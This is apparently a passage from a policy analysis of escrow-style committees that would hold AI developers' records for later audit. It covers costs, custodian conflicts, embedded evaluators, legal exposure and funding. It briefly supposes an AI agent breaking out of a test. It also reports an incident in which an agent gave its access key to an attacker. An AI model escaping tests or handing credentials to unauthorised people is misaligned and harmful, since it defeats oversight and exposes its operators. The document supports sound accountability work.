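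Sidley notes that the SEC accepts a different promise from cloud companies, to suit the way they hold electronic records, on conditions that include the broker having its own access. AI custodians would need similarly tailored wording, because a custodian can promise to supply its piece and its partial decryption, but not a readable record.

### Four places to keep the records

An AI developer could keep its own records and let embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, examine them. The records could also go to a public regulator, one commercial escrow agent, or a committee. The committee in the table is the one with seven custodians and a threshold of four.

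| Arrangement | Independence | Secrecy | Speed | Cost | If the developer goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with embedded evaluators | Low, since the developer can withhold or delete | Strong, with no copy outside | Hours, for whatever the developer agrees to show | The evaluators' salaries | Access ends, and the records may disappear |
| Public regulator | High towards the developer, low towards the government | One breach or one order exposes everything | Varies with legal procedure | Taxpayers or a levy | The records survive |
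| One escrow agent | Moderate if the developer pays | One breach exposes everything if the agent holds the key | Days after an agreed event | The cheapest outside copy | The records survive if someone has paid in advance |
| Committee | High if the members have different funders | Four custodians must leak | Days or weeks | Seven sets of staff | The records survive if someone has paid in advance |

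Developers currently choose their embedded evaluators. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to provide access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each evaluation requires. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to.

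In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, and Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

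Embedded evaluators have an advantage over an archive because they can ask an engineer what a strange log entry means. METR's team at Anthropic has particularly good conditions for this, since Anthropic's employees may, with a few exceptions, share information with it as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. But embedded evaluators see only what exists while they are at the company. Custodians could preserve the records for those who come later, so a developer could sensibly use both.

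Outside custody helps most when the developer goes bankrupt, but the contract must be drafted carefully. American bankruptcy law often invalidates contract terms that take effect only because a company has filed for bankruptcy. The custodians' right to hold the records, and the auditors' right to request them, should therefore begin with the first deposit. The developer should also pay the custodians in advance, because a custodian with unpaid bills would have to claim the money alongside the other creditors.

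A committee costs more than one escrow agent, mainly because of staff. If each of the seven custodians employed two people at $200,000 each, salaries would come to $2.8 million a year. Storing 21 checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would add about $132,000 a year at the price used earlier. A ten-year fund would need roughly $29 million before interest and inflation, which is a lot for a university spin-off but very little for a frontier developer.

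### Who could sit on the committee

Every plausible candidate has a reason to favour the developer, to harm it or to exploit its records.

| Candidate | What it contributes | Its conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Can judge whether a request makes sense | Needs the developer's goodwill for future access, and may be the auditor making the request |
| University | Has usually existed for a long time and expects to continue | May receive research grants or free computing from the developer |
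| Insurer | Loses money if a developer hides its risks | Could use the records to raise premiums or reject claims |
| Regulator | Has legal powers and can't go bankrupt | May be investigating or suing the developer |
| Cloud company | Knows how to store large files securely | Sells computing to the developer, may own part of it, and may build rival models |
| Rival developer | Understands the records and has no reason to hide a competitor's faults | Would profit from the secrets in them |

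The regulator's conflict of interest is a real concern. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the November agreements, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A California agency on OpenAI's committee would have been a custodian of evidence that its own government wanted for a lawsuit. Cloud companies are just as conflicted, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in OpenAI or Anthropic.

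A committee could not exclude all these candidates and still find seven members, but it can limit each conflict as it limits shared infrastructure, by giving no more than three seats to custodians with the same reason to misbehave. An evaluator should also recuse itself when it requests records. It then needs four of the other six custodians, which is another reason not to set the threshold at six.

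The developer should not choose the custodians, though it could reasonably veto a few. In one workable procedure, an accreditation body publishes a list of 20 qualified custodians, the developer strikes out up to three, and a public draw fills the seven seats within the limits on shared conflicts. The draw could seat an organisation the developer distrusts, but that organisation would hold only an encrypted piece and one share.

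### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Embedded evaluation has already produced a dispute over independence that custodians would face too. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

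Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the companies announced a joint business group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic said the two companies would also jointly fund a centre inside Accenture to design new products for Accenture's clients. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

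On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers signed the public letter on evaluators' independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business with them", and no payment should depend on its findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* compares the joint business group with the second condition. The group has 30,000 trained staff, so it is hard to regard it as insignificant.

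Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI is an advantage in testing models. It acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. AFP reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but thinks the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term. The deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

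Accenture depends less on Anthropic than a small evaluator would. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so losing one client would not ruin it. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that in October Anthropic listed financial and operational independence among four conditions for evaluators of frontier models. An evaluator that Anthropic pays directly, and that builds products with it, meets that condition only on a generous reading. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR was then the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access.

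METR relies on donations and accepts no money from AI companies or their executives. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also uses large amounts of free computing from developers. Donations avoid direct payment by AI companies but leave other connections in a field where most experts have worked with one another.

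Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that banking regulators station inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners or decide how long they stay.

### How thieves could reach a custodian

In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server. AI had written most of the application's code, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its access key, and the agent provided it. METR suspects the attacker found the server by looking through newly registered websites, perhaps in Certificate Transparency logs.

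Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits for public AI models. METR did not notice sooner because its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of computing and produce many false error messages. The credits were free, so METR received no bill, and the key had no spending limit.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages and scanned METR's systems with the help of AI agents. At the time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have let an outsider reach a database of unpublished evaluation data. The database should have contained nothing sensitive, but it included some output from sensitive models by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug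 or obtained private data.

METR came close to a leak even though it is a specialist organisation with security certification, consultants and barriers around confidential information. A university library or a small insurer might do worse. Split custody reduces the damage from a break-in at one custodian, but it doesn't protect an auditor's readable copies, and the evaluation data exposed in May was readable.

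The attack also affected availability. After a tip-off, METR switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. A custodian under attack would sensibly do the same, so an attacker who wanted to stop an audit might only have to scare four custodians into shutting off access at the same time.

### Courts, governments and lawsuits

A court can order a custodian to hand over what it holds. Under the standard escrow terms on Law Insider, an agent that receives such an order must promptly notify the registry. The .web agreement requires each side to notify the other before disclosing the other's confidential information to a court, unless the law forbids notice. AI custodians need a similar notice clause, but it does not help when a government serves a secret order.

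If no more than three of the seven custodians are under one government's authority, that government can neither read the records through the custodians nor shut auditors out. The committee therefore needs members in at least three jurisdictions. The limit should be based on legal control rather than where the disks are, because American law can require an American cloud company to produce data it stores abroad. The limit also prevents a court with a legitimate case from compelling enough custodians on its own, but the court can still order the developer to produce its working copy.

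Custodians also risk lawsuits from the developer. If they release a transcript to an auditor and it reaches a competitor, the developer could accuse them of disclosing a trade secret. A university could not pay the damages that a company seeking a trillion-dollar valuation might claim, so its lawyers would probably advise it not to become a custodian. The contract should protect any custodian that followed the release rule from these claims, and limit a careless custodian's liability to a sum it can insure, perhaps $10 million. The developer would bear any loss above that limit, which gives it a fair reason to keep its most valuable records out of the deposit.

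Using rival developers as custodians raises a further problem, because competition law in the United States and the European Union restricts the exchange of commercially sensitive information between competitors. Encryption hides a record's content but not its size. A rival that received pieces of 3.75 terabytes could work out that the checkpoints were 15 terabytes each and that the model had about a trillion parameters. It would also learn from the dates of the deposits when training started and stopped.

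The developer could hide this by padding its files to standard sizes and sending them on a fixed schedule, which takes extra storage. Rivals might also agree to audit one another leniently. Competition authorities would probably accept at most one rival per committee, and an independent trustee could hold that rival's seat for it.

### Deadlock during an urgent incident

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test on a Saturday and is still active when an investigator asks for its transcripts. Three custodians approve, two want to hear from the developer first, and two don't answer. The transcripts stay sealed, although nobody has acted in bad faith.

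An emergency rule could give an on-call arbiter 12 hours to decide whether the request qualifies. If it does, every custodian must release its partial decryptions within another 12 hours, even if it disagrees. A custodian that misses the deadline without good reason forfeits a bond, perhaps half its annual fee. The release would cover only the systems involved in the incident, and the investigator would read the transcripts on a supervised machine.

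This requires every custodian to have a trained person on call day and night. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, so seven desks would need 35 and cost about $7 million a year at the salary assumed above. Having staff take turns carrying a phone would be much cheaper and somewhat slower. The rule also leaves less time to spot a forged request, so the custodians should still call the investigator back on a known number. The records cannot be opened if four custodians refuse and accept the penalty.

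### Capture through funding

A slow change in what custodians consider reasonable is a bigger danger than outright bribery. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists several ways this happens to assessors, who may rely on regular contracts with one company, own its shares, or hope for a job there. Its main example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, which also paid it millions in consulting fees. AI evaluators already face what NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls a lopsided power dynamic with the companies they assess.

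A custodian that wants its contract renewed might make a series of demands on auditors that each look like caution, first asking for one more document, then for a narrower request.

To prevent this, developers could pay a fixed levy into a common fund, which would pay the custodians for terms of several years. No custodian could get more than 10% of its income from the fund for holding any one developer's records, or do other significant business with a developer whose records it holds. Both conditions are necessary. Accenture, for example, would easily pass the income test and be excluded only by the ban on other business.

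Pooled payment has a long history in safety inspection. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded what became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, an association to inspect and insure boilers. The founders paid for inspections together, so no inspector depended on a single boiler owner.

The income limit would exclude small organisations. A custodian that received $400,000 a year for one developer's records would need a total income of at least $4 million. The ban on other business would rule out most large cloud companies and many consultancies, which have the best storage. Whoever ran the fund would also become a target for improper influence, so the fund should publish its payments and have no say over individual audits.

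### Departures without successors

If each of the seven custodians has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, and the committee fills every vacancy, it can expect three or four departures in ten years. If it leaves three vacancies unfilled, all four remaining custodians have to respond to every request, and a fourth unfilled vacancy makes the records unreadable.

The custodians should therefore keep an eighth organisation on standby, already vetted and under contract. A member that wants to leave would give 12 months' notice and stay until its successor held a working share. If a member vanished, the others would have 30 days to bring in the standby and renew all the shares. While fewer than six members were active, new deposits would not count towards the developer's obligations, giving it a reason to help find a replacement rather than let the committee shrink.

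A standby organisation on full pay would increase the staff budget by a seventh and would usually have nothing to do. The long notice period would also deter some candidates, and no contract can make a bankrupt custodian serve it.

### The developers' objection

Developers have good reasons to resist opening their records to auditors. Model weights, training methods and test transcripts are among their most valuable secrets, and a leak can't be undone. A competitor could use them to save years of research. A hostile state could remove a stolen model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks or weapons research, so secrecy protects the public as well as shareholders. Anthropic withholds some details of its models' architecture even from METR's embedded team, because evaluators may also work for other companies. The team works behind an information barrier that keeps what it learns from other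 METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic.

A developer could fairly object that shared custody would require it to send its secrets to seven organisations with weaker security than its own, some of them abroad. Encryption protects the pieces today, but a thief could keep them until better computers can break it. The custodians' software would be new, their staff would include people the developer has never met, and none of the custodians could pay for the damage from a leak. The stored records would attract litigants as well as thieves. Engineers who knew that outsiders might read every log might move their frank discussions elsewhere, leaving auditors with tidier but less useful records. A developer that joined voluntarily would also bear costs and risks that its competitors avoided.

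Several of these objections have answers. A developer can deposit hashes of its model weights instead of the weights themselves, since most investigations start with transcripts and change logs. Developers already trust cloud companies, contractors and now embedded evaluators with readable secrets, whereas a custodian never receives a readable record. A levy or legal duty that applied to every frontier developer would remove the disadvantage of going first. The tests and agents that matter most generate their logs automatically, so those logs don't depend on engineers writing frankly.

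The answer on secrecy is weaker than it sounds because records other than the weights can also contain trade secrets. OpenAI limited quotations from its agents' reasoning on intellectual property grounds, so a developer could argue that the transcripts reveal how it trains its models. Someone would have to decide which transcripts are too sensitive to deposit. A developer making that decision could use the exemption to hide an incident, while an outsider would have to read the transcripts first.

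Nobody can yet estimate the risk that custodians will lose shares or leak records worth billions, because there is no data on how often this happens. A trial could start with transcripts of tests on models the developer has retired, where a leak would do the least harm. It would show whether seven organisations can do the job, though it would attract few of the attackers who would target records of current models.
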